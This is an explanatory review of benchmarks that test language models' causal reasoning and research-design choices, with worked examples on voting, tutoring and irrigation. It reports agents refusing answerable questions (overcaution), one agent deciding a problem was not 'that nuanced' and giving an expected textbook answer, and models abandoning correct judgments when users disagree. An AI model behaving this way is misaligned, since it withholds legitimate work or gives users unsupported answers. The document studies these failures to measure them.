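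Rewording the questions lowered the average for the two reinforcement learning methods to 85.7 percent and SFT's score to 62.2 percent. Another test reworded the questions and also removed the line that named the task, such as "consider the effect of treatment on the treated". SFT fell to 39.5 percent, while the two reinforcement learning methods averaged 89.6 percent. The meaningless names in the training data seem to have helped when the task was not named. A GRPO model trained only on realistic names scored 89.1 percent on CaLM but 52.7 percent on the test without task names.

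The missing-information test is less convincing. Chen and colleagues removed two necessary facts from each question and told the model to reply "LACK_CONDITION" if it could not solve the problem. Since every question lacked something, a model that always gave this reply would score 100 percent.

The skill also transfers only partly to other tests. The GRPO model's score on CLadder rose from 57.7 to 71.9 percent with training, but Qwen3-32B had reached 84 percent in Vamosi and Forkert's study without such training.

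Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, also found an advantage for reinforcement learning, but only for some model sizes and question types. They gave Qwen2.5 models complete descriptions of ten-variable causal models and accepted answers that were correct to two decimals. When models were trained and tested on the same kind of question, reinforcement learning beat SFT on association and intervention for models with at least 7 billion parameters. It did worse than SFT for the 3-billion-parameter model, which could rarely complete the calculations to begin with, and on counterfactuals at every size. Part of its advantage may come from letting models write out their working, since the SFT models had to answer directly.

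CauGym's counterfactual questions may be easier because they include fewer than four probabilities on average, mostly the ones the formula needs. In the questions by Lu and colleagues, a model must pick out the relevant parts of a full description. It must also infer the chance factors behind what happened, a step CauGym's formulas don't require.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the errors of three of their models by the step where they occurred. Arithmetic errors affected at most 2 percent of answers on any task. The GRPO model's remaining mistakes mostly came from choosing the wrong adjustment set or, on questions about necessity and sufficiency, from applying the formula incorrectly.

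### Wrong answers or wrong format?

The large untrained models' low scores probably understate what they can calculate. Qwen3-235B scored 5.9 percent on the CaLM tasks, compared with 27.2 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model before training. It got almost no average treatment effects right and scored zero on four other tasks, but scored 18 percent on ETT and 23 percent on natural direct effects. Chen and colleagues do not analyse its failures, but since the average treatment effect is the simplest quantity on the list, this pattern looks more like a problem with the form of the answers than an inability to calculate it.

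Such problems could easily arise because the marking requires an exact match in a set format, normally a number with four decimals and a "yes" or "no". The field for the number is called "PROB", although the answer is often a difference between two probabilities. In the congestion example, a model could reasonably enter 0.0511, the probability of high appearance under high congestion. The cold start alone raised the small model's score on necessity from 1.4 to 78.8 percent. That brief training taught the model how to report the answer and may also have taught it the formula.

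The reversed "yes" in the congestion example could matter too, because all ETT questions share a template and others may have the same error. o3 got only 30 percent of them right and DeepSeek-R1 got 22 percent. DeepSeek-R1's overall score *rose* by 8 points on the reworded questions, and at least some of the rewordings fixed the mismatch. The GRPO model scored 90 percent on the original ETT questions, but if the key is often reversed, it learned partly to give reversed answers.

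Format does not explain everything, however. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 40.7 percent on questions that required adjustment for a confounder, although these asked for answers in the same form. In one, low market demand affects stress, and talent confounds the relationship. Averaging the effects for low and high talent by the size of each group gives

0.6188 × (0.7671 − 0.8770) + 0.3812 × (0.7114 − 0.8610) = −0.1250

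A model that left out the weights would get about −0.130. This and the correct answer both round to −0.13, so marking to four decimals catches some real errors. The gap between 57.0 and 93.5 percent therefore reflects differences in both causal skill and familiarity with the test, and the published scores don't separate the two.

### Writing the graph before the answer

Li, Shen and colleagues trained models to write out a causal graph and reason from it before answering. They had DeepSeek-R1 write graphs and explanations for CLadder questions, and kept those that led to the right answer. To check whether the graph and explanation mattered, they also trained models on the questions and answers alone.

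| Percent correct on CLadder | Best prompting method | Trained on answers only | Trained on graph, reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 87.3 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3 | 74.9 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 67.6 | 92.8 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3 | 69.6 | 72.5 |

Three of the four models did much better with the fuller training. We can't tell from this comparison whether the graph was responsible, because the answers-only version also left out the written reasoning. Llama's 95.3 percent is not evidence that it reasons better than people, because the training and test questions came from the same generator. Clarke and colleagues got Llama 3.1 8B above 94 percent by training it on 16,000 CLadder answers without graphs or explanations.

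Li and colleagues hoped that better causal reasoning would also reduce hallucination. They tested this on HaluEval, which asks models to tell hallucinated text from factual text in dialogue, question answering and summaries. Llama scored 54.9 percent after training, up from 51.7 percent with the best prompting method. The other three models gained between 0.2 and 4.9 points. The abstract reports "10% improvements", which is closer to Llama's gain over one of the weaker prompting methods, which scored 43.4 percent. Guessing gives about 50 percent, so even the trained models could barely do the task. Llama also gained 3 points on WIQA, a test of cause and effect in descriptions of processes, but with only 212 questions, that gain could easily be chance.

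All of this training starts from a graph that the question describes. Okumura points out that CLadder supplies the graph and the numbers, so it never tests whether the available evidence justifies a causal conclusion. The same is true of CauGym, whose questions also rule out any unmentioned causes. An analyst with a real dataset has to decide which variables are confounders and whether important ones are missing. A model with perfect scores on these tests still couldn't choose between −5 and +20 points for the drug unless someone told it what the rows of the table represented.

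## Choosing a research design for a real dataset

A real dataset is a file of columns with a short description, and the analyst has to find a comparison in it that can support a causal claim. The *research design* is the source of that comparison.

### Five designs

Suppose that a town wants to know whether tutoring raises pupils' exam marks. Pupils who get tutoring may have richer parents, or they may have been struggling already, so comparing them directly with everyone else would be misleading. An analyst has five common ways around this:

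- In an *experiment*, a lottery decides who gets tutoring. The two groups then differ only by chance, and the effect is the difference between their average marks.
- With *adjustment for observed variables*, there is no lottery, but the data record everything that affects both tutoring and marks. The analyst compares pupils who are alike in these respects and averages the differences, as with age in the drug table. One important unrecorded confounder is enough to spoil the result.
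- An *instrument* is something that changes who gets tutoring but affects marks in no other way, such as an invitation sent to randomly chosen pupils. The effect of tutoring is the invitation's effect on marks divided by its effect on attendance.
- A *cutoff* design, or regression discontinuity, works if tutoring goes only to pupils who scored below 50 on an earlier test. Pupils who scored 49 and 51 are nearly alike, so the effect is the jump in average marks at 50.
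- *Difference-in-differences* compares changes over time. If marks rise from 60 to 70 in a school that introduces tutoring, and from 55 to 61 in one that doesn't, the effect is (70 − 60) − (61 − 55) = 4 marks. This assumes that the first school would also have gained 6 marks without tutoring.

These designs estimate the effect of tutoring for different groups of pupils. The experiment gives the average effect for everyone in the lottery, while difference-in-differences gives it for the school that introduced tutoring. The cutoff gives it only for pupils who scored near 50, and the invitation only for pupils who would attend if invited but not otherwise. Tutoring may help some of these groups more than others, so the analyst has to state which group the estimand covers.

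### Does voting become a habit?

People who vote in one election are more likely to vote in the next. Voting may be habit-forming, or some people may care more about politics. Coppock and Green (2016), in *Is Voting Habit Forming?*, separated the two explanations with data from an experiment in Michigan. Before the municipal elections of November 2007, researchers had sent letters to randomly chosen households. Some letters only urged people to vote, and others also listed the household's past voting record.

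Nobody can assign people to vote at random, but the letters were random, so they can serve as an instrument. The treatment is voting in November 2007, and the outcome is voting in the presidential primary of January 2008. Without a letter, 28.2 percent of people voted in November. A letter showing the household's 2005 record raised this by 5.0 points. Coppock and Green's estimate for this letter implies that it also raised turnout in January by about 1.87 points. The effect of voting in November is therefore

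1.87 ÷ 5.0 ≈ 0.37, or 37 points.

We can see why the division works by considering 10,000 people who got this letter. Assuming the letter put nobody off voting, about 2,820 would have voted in November anyway, about 6,680 stayed at home despite the letter, and 500 voted because of it. If the letter could affect January only by getting people to vote in November, it made no difference to the other 9,500. The 187 or so extra voters in January must then all be among the 500 who voted in November because of it, which is about 37 percent of them. Statisticians call these 500 people *compliers*, and the average effect among them is the *local average treatment effect* (LATE). Combining all the letters, Coppock and Green estimated the LATE at 33.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 47.

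This figure doesn't apply to the other 9,500 people, because the letters didn't change whether they voted in November. The effect can also be quite different for other compliers. Among people who voted in an August 2006 primary because of similar letters, the effect on voting in the same January primary was 14 points. *Measuring the Habit-forming Effects of Voting*, Coppock and Green's (2015) summary of the work, puts the average effect at about 10 points and stresses that it varies by place, time and voter. A model that reported 33.6 points as the effect of voting on people in general would be making an unsupported claim, even if all its calculations were correct.

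The assumption that the letters worked only through the November vote may also be wrong, because people might still remember in January that somebody was checking their record. Coppock and Green could test a version of this concern because some recipients got a second letter just before the November 2008 election. It raised turnout by only 0.2 points (standard error 0.5). That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because at least 84 percent of the compliers would vote in that presidential election, which left a reminder little room to raise turnout.

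### Where GPT-5.3 went wrong

Sawarni and colleagues use this voting study as the sample question for *CausalReasoningBenchmark*. The current version has 174 questions about 139 datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, the model gets the data file and a description of its columns. It fills in a form with the design, the estimand, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables, and details such as the instrument or the cutoff. It then runs code to produce an estimate and a standard error.

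The form counts as fully correct only if every entry passes. Extra control variables are allowed unless they are on a list of harmful ones, such as mediators and colliders. For the voting question, the correct form lists the letters as the instrument and LATE as the estimand. The question hints at the estimand because it is about people whose turnout the letters changed.

Sawarni and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3, with reasoning and Python.

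| Design | Questions | Right design | Whole form right | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
| Cutoff | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| Adjustment | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
| Instrument | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |
| Experiment | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| All | 174 | 81.0% | 37.9% | 13.5% |

The estimates were better than the forms. Overall, 83 percent fell within the reference answer's 95 percent confidence interval, and only two of the 174 were clearly in the wrong direction. But in about a fifth of cases, the model's answer and the reference answer differed on whether there was a statistically significant effect, which is often what readers most want to know.

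The estimates based on instruments were the least accurate, possibly because they involve dividing by a small number. If a model measured the letter's effect on November turnout as 4 points instead of 5, the estimated effect of voting would rise from 37 to 47 points.

GPT-5.3 made at least one mistake on 108 of the forms, and 45 percent of these contained several kinds.

| Mistake | Questions |
|---|---|
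| Left out required control variables | 42 |
| Included harmful control variables | 10 |
| Labelled the effect at a cutoff LATE instead of CATE | 28 |
| Other wrong estimands | 16 |
| Took an adjustment study for an experiment | 24 |
| Other wrong designs | 9 |
| Wrong treatment variable | 22 |
| Wrong outcome variable | 7 |
| Wrong details of an instrument design | 9 |
| Wrong details of a cutoff or difference-in-differences design | 7 |

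Missing controls were the most common mistake. In two questions about whether gender quotas in parliaments change public spending on health, GPT-5.3 listed no controls. The reference answer requires controls for five characteristics of each country, measured in an earlier period, including its level of democracy, oil income and trade. Countries that differ in these respects may have had different trends in health spending even without quotas, and a difference-in-differences estimate would then include that difference in the estimated effect of quotas.

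In other cases, the model failed to identify the feature of the data that made a causal claim possible. One study tests whether growing up with more sisters changes men's attitudes to women's rights. Its instrument is whether the next-younger sibling is a girl, which is close to random. GPT-5.3 identified the right treatment and outcome but named no instrument, and chose to adjust for observed variables instead. This is riskier because the share of sisters is not fully random. For example, parents who keep having children until they get a boy may have more daughters and also pass on different attitudes.

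### How much depends on the answer key

One of the largest categories in the error table comes from the cutoff questions. In 28 of the 44, GPT-5.3 gave the estimand as LATE, while the reference answer was CATE, the *conditional average treatment effect*. A CATE is the average effect among cases with a given characteristic, here a position right at the cutoff. One such question concerns elections to Japan's lower house, where the cutoff is the vote margin that separates winners from losers.

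The reference follows a standard definition of the effect. Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021) define it as the expected difference between treated and untreated outcomes at the cutoff, without restricting it to compliers. The benchmark takes most of its cutoff studies from their review, *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*.

If the cutoff strictly decides who gets the treatment, everyone at the cutoff is a complier, so the effect among compliers there equals the effect among everyone there. When the cutoff only makes treatment more likely, as when people become eligible to vote at 18, the complier effect is the right estimand, and Coppock and Green use it in their analyses of young voters. Many economists also call any effect at a cutoff "local" because it applies only near the cutoff. Writing "LATE" without "at the cutoff" is imprecise, but it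 is a much smaller mistake than choosing the wrong comparison.

The 24 studies mistaken for experiments all use data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP) and concern whether specialist home visits improve children's cognitive scores. The description lists 25 background variables and doesn't mention random assignment. GPT-5.3 treated the data as a randomised trial, and Sawarni and colleagues attribute this to the word "assignment" in the question.

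Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.3 recalled that the original programme, in the 1980s, was a randomised trial, which is true of the programme but not of the file it was given. The version that researchers use to test causal methods comes from the statistician Jennifer Hill. In 2011 she removed a non-random part of the treated group, so the remaining groups are no longer comparable without adjustment, and she simulated the outcomes. The benchmark's 25 variables match Hill's version, so the reference is probably right.

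Either way, this is closer to one mistake made 24 times than to 24 separate failures. It also inflates the count of missing controls, because an analysis that treats the data as experimental doesn't need adjustment. The breakdown by design implies that 20 of the 51 questions with any error in the controls were adjustment questions, and at least 16 of those came from IHDP. The practical damage was small, with a median error of only 4 percent on adjustment questions.

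Accepting "LATE" in the 28 cutoff questions would raise the share of fully correct forms from 38 percent to at most 54 percent. Accepting the IHDP answers as well would raise it to at most 68 percent. Even under this very lenient reading, at least 32 percent of the forms would be wrong, and probably more, because many of the newly accepted answers may contain other mistakes.

### Textbook data and real studies

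An earlier test, QRData (2024), had 411 questions about data tables, and some of the questions asked for a causal effect. It scored only the final answer, so the score couldn't show whether a wrong number came from a bad design or a coding mistake. Its questions could also give away part of the analysis, for instance by asking for "the average treatment effect". Sawarni and colleagues drew on QRData for some of their textbook questions.

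*CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It also reuses causal questions from QRData but removes such hints. The IHDP question, for example, is now simply what effect home visits had on infants' cognitive scores. *CauSciBench* combines these textbook questions with others based on published studies and synthetic data, for a total of more than 300.

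Models did much worse on the published studies. GPT-5-mini's score for choosing the method, averaged over four ways of prompting, was 54 on these studies and 82 on both textbook and synthetic data. Acharya and colleagues give the more likely reason, which is that real files have more variables, messier values and more complicated designs. Models may have seen the textbook datasets in training, but that can't explain why they did equally well on newly simulated ones.

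The table compares four OpenAI models on real studies to show which parts of the task improved most. The method score is an F1 score out of 100, and the other columns show the percentage correct.

| Model | Method | Treatment | Outcome | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17.9 | 83.9 | 92.6 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 77.7 | 95.0 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 55.3 |
| o3 | 64.6 | 83.0 | 94.7 | 51.9 |

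The stronger models were far better at choosing a method but hardly better at choosing controls. GPT-5.3 chose the right controls in 71 percent of cases on *CausalReasoningBenchmark*. The two tests score controls differently, so this result doesn't show that newer models have improved.

When models chose the wrong method, it was often ordinary least squares, the standard form of regression. *CauSciBench* describes this as defaulting to methods that capture correlation. That is a little harsh, because regression estimates a causal effect if it includes all the confounders. In many of these studies, though, the researchers chose another design because they couldn't measure all the confounders.

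David Card's 1993 study of schooling and wages is an example. People who stay in school longer may also be more able or more ambitious, and the data include neither trait. Card therefore used the presence of a four-year college in a person's home county as an instrument, assuming that it affects wages only by making it easier to continue studying. The reference answer is that a year of education raises the logarithm of wages by 0.132, which is a wage increase of about 14 percent. A model that runs an ordinary regression on the same file gets a plausible number but cannot separate the effect of schooling from that of ability.

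All the models in *CauSciBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and even GPT-5.3 is now several releases old. Newer models might do much better, as they did on *CausalDS*, but each *CausalDS* problem came with a description of what causes what. *Causal AI Scientist*, an agent that follows a decision tree to choose a research design, had the best average score across model families on *CauSciBench*.

Models may also get considerable help from the data files. For example, a column of vote margins suggests a cutoff design, and a column of random mailings suggests an instrument. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removed this help by giving models only a description of a policy and its setting. On 74 papers published in 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 49 percent for naming the type of design each paper used, and Claude Sonnet 4, the best unaided model, scored 54 percent. Always answering "difference-in-differences"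 would have been right for 57 percent of the papers, since 42 of the 74 used that design.

Several designs can suit the same policy. Researchers studying a tax reform might choose between difference-in-differences and an instrument based on which data they could get, and the models had no data. A model could propose a sensible study and still lose marks because the researchers had used a different design.

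### When the reference is only one good answer

Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own benchmark, which has a single reference for each question even though other designs might be defensible. The same design can also produce more than one defensible estimate. In a cutoff study, an analyst must decide how far from the cutoff to look. Using only cases very close to it makes the groups more alike but leaves little data, while a wider range gives a more precise estimate from less comparable cases. Stommes and colleagues explain that no choice is intrinsically correct, so some of GPT-5.3's 21 percent median error on cutoff questions could reflect reasonable disagreement.

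A published result may not be close to the truth either. Stommes and colleagues reviewed 45 cutoff studies in leading political science journals and found about three times as many main results just above the usual threshold for statistical significance as just below it. When they reanalysed the studies with available data, the estimates hardly changed but the uncertainty grew. Most of the studies were too small to detect anything but large effects. If researchers and journals mostly publish significant results, many published effects will be too large, and a model that reproduces one of these exactly will be wrong by the same amount.

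*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score can depend on what the reference includes. The researchers had nine models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read descriptions of 23 published studies and commit to a design before seeing any data. Language-model agents then compared 187 of these designs with a reference. On the first comparison, 12 percent had no critical mismatch. Dropping the field on how to calculate uncertainty raised this to 29 percent. The share reached 75 percent once they also dropped 318 mismatches on points that the descriptions did not settle.

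The models' designs stayed the same while the grading rules changed. Zhang and colleagues chose these rules after reading the verdicts, so the 75 percent figure is no more objective than the 12 percent one, and they base no claims on either. But penalising a model for not guessing a convention it was never told about measures the wrong thing. Under the final rule, a quarter of the designs still had a serious fault, such as misreading an estimand that the description stated explicitly.

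Their next experiment avoids some of this dispute by measuring how the design affects the answer. For each study, they made a synthetic dataset with the same structure and a known reference estimate. The models wrote code for their own design and, separately, for the reference design, which came with the conventions the models would otherwise have had to guess. The models recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15.0 percent of runs with their own designs and 51.5 percent with the reference design.

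Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good design matters but is not enough, since nearly half the runs given one still failed. But most of those failures seem to have come from code that didn't run. The models had one attempt and couldn't fix errors, and GPT-4o never wrote a working script for its own designs. In the 66 cases where a model's code ran with both its own design and the good one, the success rate rose from 36 to 98.5 percent with the good design. These were probably the easier cases, but they suggest that models can usually carry out a fully specified analysis once their code runs.

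The size of the improvement is less certain. Claude agents built the reference designs, and the two Claude models benefited most from them. Excluding those two models, success rose from 9.3 to 39.4 percent. The researchers later added six studies and, for the last two, fixed every convention in advance. On those two studies, only the Claude models improved.

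## Stating uncertainty and declining to answer

A sound research design can still fail to answer the question somebody asked. In one scene in *CausalDS*, farmers in a dry region receive subsidies for irrigating their fields. A farmer irrigates only if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil lets water through. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but fields with impermeable subsoil erode more anyway because water runs off them, and nobody recorded how permeable the subsoil is.

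Permeability is therefore a hidden confounder, and no adjustment can remove the confounding. The subsidy is an instrument, but as in the voting study, the instrument reveals the effect only among the cases it can influence. Those cases exclude farmers on impermeable soil, who never irrigate, whatever the subsidy.

To see what is missing, suppose that half the fields are permeable and that a lottery gives half of all fields a subsidy large enough to matter.

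| | Erosion without irrigation | Erosion with irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Permeable fields | 1 ton per hectare | 3 tons |
| Impermeable fields | 4 tons | Never observed |

Fields without the subsidy yield 2.5 tons on average. With the subsidy, farmers irrigate the permeable half of the fields, and the average rises to 3.5 tons. The subsidy adds 1 ton and brings irrigation to half the fields, so the estimated effect of irrigation is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 tons. This estimate is correct for permeable fields. Irrigation might add 2 tons or 6 on impermeable fields, so the average effect over all fields could be 2 tons or 4, and the data would be the same in both cases.

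A model that gives 2 tons as the average effect over all fields is therefore hallucinating. It could correctly report 2 tons for the permeable fields, or a range for all fields. If erosion always lies between 0 and 10 tons, irrigating an impermeable field changes it by between −4 and +6 tons, so the average effect over all fields lies between −1 and +4 tons.

Leban and colleagues gave twelve agents the irrigation scene three times each. The task asked which variables an adjustment must leave out, but agents could also answer that the average effect is not identifiable, which is correct. Only GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave that answer every time. Seven agents claimed in all three runs that the effect is identifiable without adjustment, which here could only mean through the subsidy.

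The agents reached this mistake in different ways. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy might reveal only the effect among compliers, then decided that "the problem might not be that nuanced" and gave what it expected the textbook answer to be. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects add up, so that irrigation does the same damage on every field. Under that assumption, 2 tons would be the right average in the example above. Economists sometimes assume this too, but nothing in the story supports it, and readers can judge the assumption only if the analyst states it.

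### Twelve agents on the same exams

Leban and colleagues can grade whether an agent was right to decline a question because they create each scene from a hidden structural causal model. A program generates the causal graph and the equations. A language model then names the variables and writes a story, and a further check compares the story with the graph. Software determines from the graph whether each question has an answer, and calculates most of the answers from the equations. The agents get the story and the data files. They can run code but can't use the internet. In many scenes, the files replace some variables with several noisy measurements and give the true values for only a small share of the rows.

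The "realistic" exam has 100 tasks, 16 of them unanswerable, and the hard exam has 200, of which 56 are unanswerable and most involve very noisy data. The realistic exam has a larger share of unanswerable questions than the published material that Leban and colleagues used as a guide. In that material, 99.6 percent of the questions were answerable, so they had to decide how many unanswerable ones to include. That may also help explain Kimi's guess, since textbooks and papers rarely include questions that cannot be answered from their data.

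The agents had little trouble reading the story. When a task asked for the causal graph, they got it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts, and three of the six exceptions were safety refusals by Claude Fable 5.1. They differed in deciding what the graph allowed them to conclude. The first two columns below show how many tasks with a right-or-wrong answer each agent passed, including abstentions. The other two show the share of unanswerable questions on which each agent abstained, calculated by combining the appendix's rates for separate task types.

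| Percent, average of three runs | Passed, realistic | Passed, hard | Abstained when unanswerable, realistic | Abstained when unanswerable, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 90.4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 77 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 65.2 | 60 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7 | 64.5 | 60 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.8 | 78.5 | 56 | 80 |
| K2-MoVA 36B | 72.1 | 71.7 | 54 | 76 |
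| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 85.4 | 52 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5 | 83.9 | 50 | 90 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 46 | 76 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 66.5 | 57.6 | 44 | 58 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7 | 64.0 | 35 | 51 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2 | 47.4 | 31 | 44 |

Leban and colleagues write in their summary that models which correctly answer nearly every identifiable question abstain on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. That fits the realistic exam, where the eleven agents other than GPT-6 Astra abstain on an average of 52 percent of such questions. On the hard exam, the same eleven average 69 percent, and several exceed 80. The difference is probably due in part to the type of question, since thirteen of the hard exam's unanswerable questions share a structure that ten of the twelve agents recognized more than 92 percent of the time. The realistic exam's figures are also based on only 16 questions.

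Instruments misled the agents most. Across both exams, the agents wrongly treated an effect as identifiable 796 times, including 502 times in scenes built around an instrument and 243 times in larger graphs that contained something like one. On the hard exam, an agent typically used 116,000 tokens (the units of text that models read and write) when it answered an unanswerable question, compared with 26,000 when it correctly abstained, because it often ran a full analysis of a quantity that the data could not reveal. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote a single script and submitted the result.

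### Intervals that are too narrow

On answerable questions, the agents' 95 percent confidence intervals for causal effects should have contained the true value about 95 percent of the time, but they did so in only 39 percent of 2,231 cases. The rate was 79 percent when the data recorded every variable directly and 29 percent with the noisiest measurements. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 46 percent, and its poor intervals are the main reason it came fourth overall on the hard exam, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

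Leban and colleagues classify nearly three quarters of the misses, 984 of 1,358, as intervals centered on the truth but too narrow. Half of these would have needed to be at least 2.7 times as wide. The reason may be how the agents calculated their intervals. Nearly all of them used a standard formula or the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the rows of the data and recalculates the estimate each time. Both methods measure how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample.

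Noisy measurements add a second source of error. Suppose an agent has to use satellite readings to infer which fields were irrigated, using a rule it fitted to the few fields where the truth is known. If the rule is slightly wrong, the same error affects every bootstrap sample, unless the agent refits the rule each time. The estimates then agree closely, so the interval is narrow, even though they may all be off in the same direction. This can't fully explain the low coverage, which was below 95 percent even without noisy measurements.

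"Centered on the truth" is also a generous description. An estimate counts as acceptable if its error, divided by one plus the size of the true effect, is at most 0.25. When the true effect is small, an estimate can meet this standard and still be badly wrong. In one hard scene, the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". The estimate missed six sevenths of the effect, but its error score was 0.104 ÷ 1.121 = 0.09, well within the limit.

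In this scene, all eight leading agents gave similar estimates and missed the true value in every run. The treatment worked through a mediator for which the data contained only noisy measurements, and noise makes a variable's link with the outcome look weaker than it is. A wider interval around −0.017 would have covered the true effect, but it would also have covered zero. So some misses that look like mere overconfidence come from biased estimates, and the agents needed to correct for the noise as well as widen their intervals.

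### The same question asked again

A user normally runs an analysis once, so it matters whether a second run would give the same answer. The agents' point estimates usually changed little between runs, but their decisions about whether to answer did change. The realistic exam has five unanswerable questions about whether and how an effect can be identified. Qwen 3.6 35B recognized each of the five as unanswerable in at least one of three runs, but recognized only one of them in every run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognized four in at least one run and none in every run. GPT-6 Astra abstained on every run of every unanswerable task in both exams, with one exception.

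Some numerical answers varied widely too. In one scene, the true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs. Almost every case with a low value of the confounder was treated, and almost none with a high value was. Because few treated cases resembled untreated ones, the estimate depended on how the agent extrapolated from one group to the other. Fitting a straight line or a simple curve gave estimates close to the true effect, while a more flexible curve gave 0.11. An interval calculated after choosing one of these methods leaves out the uncertainty about which to choose.

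A problem's wording can also change whether a model answers or abstains. Leban and colleagues wrote four versions of each of ten problems, keeping the graph and numbers the same but changing the setting and variable names. Kimi K2.6's results changed substantially on one problem and Qwen's on three. On one of these problems, both models abstained on the same two versions even though the effect was identifiable.

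In another problem, the effect was not identifiable. Qwen recognized this in three stories but not in the fourth, where rain gauges and satellites gave two separate measurements of rainfall, but the true amount was unrecorded. Two such measurements can stand in for a hidden confounder only under extra assumptions, which Qwen neither stated nor checked. It seems to have applied a familiar method where its conditions did not hold.

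Leban and colleagues attribute this instability to the models, since a competent analyst would give the same answer to all four stories. That is fair, but they tested only two open-weight models, with one attempt per story, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

### Refusing too much

An agent can also go wrong by abstaining too readily. A hidden confounder does not always make an effect unidentifiable. Suppose that richer parents buy more tutoring and also raise their children's marks in other ways, and that nobody recorded income. Suppose also that tutoring works only by making pupils practise more, and that income affects practice only through tutoring. The data can then reveal the effect of tutoring in two steps:

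1. Tutored pupils practise 3 hours a week more than others. Income cannot explain this, because it affects practice only through tutoring.
2. Among pupils with the same amount of tutoring, each extra hour of practice goes with 2 more marks. Income cannot explain this either, because holding tutoring fixed blocks the path from practice back to income.

If every hour of practice helps equally, the effect of tutoring is 3 × 2 = 6 marks. Pearl calls the general rule the front-door criterion. In *CausalDS*, agents often noticed a hidden confounder in such scenes and abstained without trying this method. Refusals of answerable questions made up 19 percent of the agents' reasoning errors and 41 percent of GPT-5.5's. On the hard exam, GPT-5.5 wrongly abstained more often than it answered questions it should have declined.

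CauGym's missing-information test cannot detect this fault because every question in it lacks necessary information, but the benchmark in *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) can. It has 5,147 short cases in ten fields, from medicine to sport, each with a scenario and a causal claim. In one part, the model decides whether the evidence justifies the claim. The invalid claims involve ten kinds of trap, such as reverse causation, and the valid ones are supported by eight kinds of sound evidence, such as assignment by lottery or by a cutoff.

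The benchmark reports *Utility*, the share of valid claims that a model accepts, and *Safety*, the share of invalid claims that it rejects. A model that rejects every claim has perfect Safety but zero Utility, and its user would never learn that anything works. Its accuracy still looks good if most claims are invalid, as on Corr2Cause. Geng and colleagues list this "Skepticism Trap" among the failures that overall accuracy hides.

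Another part of the benchmark grades how well a model refuses. The model must name the specific problem, ask for the information that would resolve it, and decline to endorse the claim until it has that information. It gets no credit for saying that more research is needed. In the irrigation example, a good refusal would explain that the subsidy never leads to irrigation on impermeable fields, ask what irrigation does there, and decline to give an overall average until that is known. The benchmark also measures how often a model detects a flaw but endorses the claim anyway, and how often it abandons a correct judgment when a user disagrees.

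Geng and colleagues count an instrument among the valid designs, while in *CausalDS* the correct response to the irrigation scene is that the effect is not identifiable. Both can be right because they concern different claims. The subsidy, which is the instrument, can support the claim that irrigation increases erosion on some fields without revealing the average effect across all fields. An agent that only abstained would leave out this useful finding, but *CausalDS* gives no credit for a correct answer to a narrower question.

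### Choosing an experiment

An experiment would measure the average effect of irrigation, which could not be estimated from the subsidy. If somebody irrigated a random half of all fields, and irrigation added 6 tons on impermeable ones, the irrigated fields would average 6.5 tons and the others 2.5, so the average effect would be 4 tons.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the right experiment themselves. In its ACED-Repair test, an agent is given a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or data center, whose output has dropped. The agent can measure the system as it runs or set any of about 25 controls and observe the result. It has 15 experiments, after which it must recommend a fix and explain what went wrong. Some controls act on the cause of the problem, while others do nothing, do harm, or only relieve the symptoms. A program assigns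 these roles at random, so knowing how a real greenhouse works is of little help.

A fix passes if it achieves at least 90 percent of the improvement from the best fix the researchers' search found. An answer is accepted only if its fix passes and its explanation is mostly correct. On 54 systems, averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted 43 percent of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol's 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5's 17 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4 percent. The next table shows how often each agent reached each step in its first run. A "true control" acts on the cause.

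| Percent of systems | Tested a true control by itself | Also in the helpful direction | Tried a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

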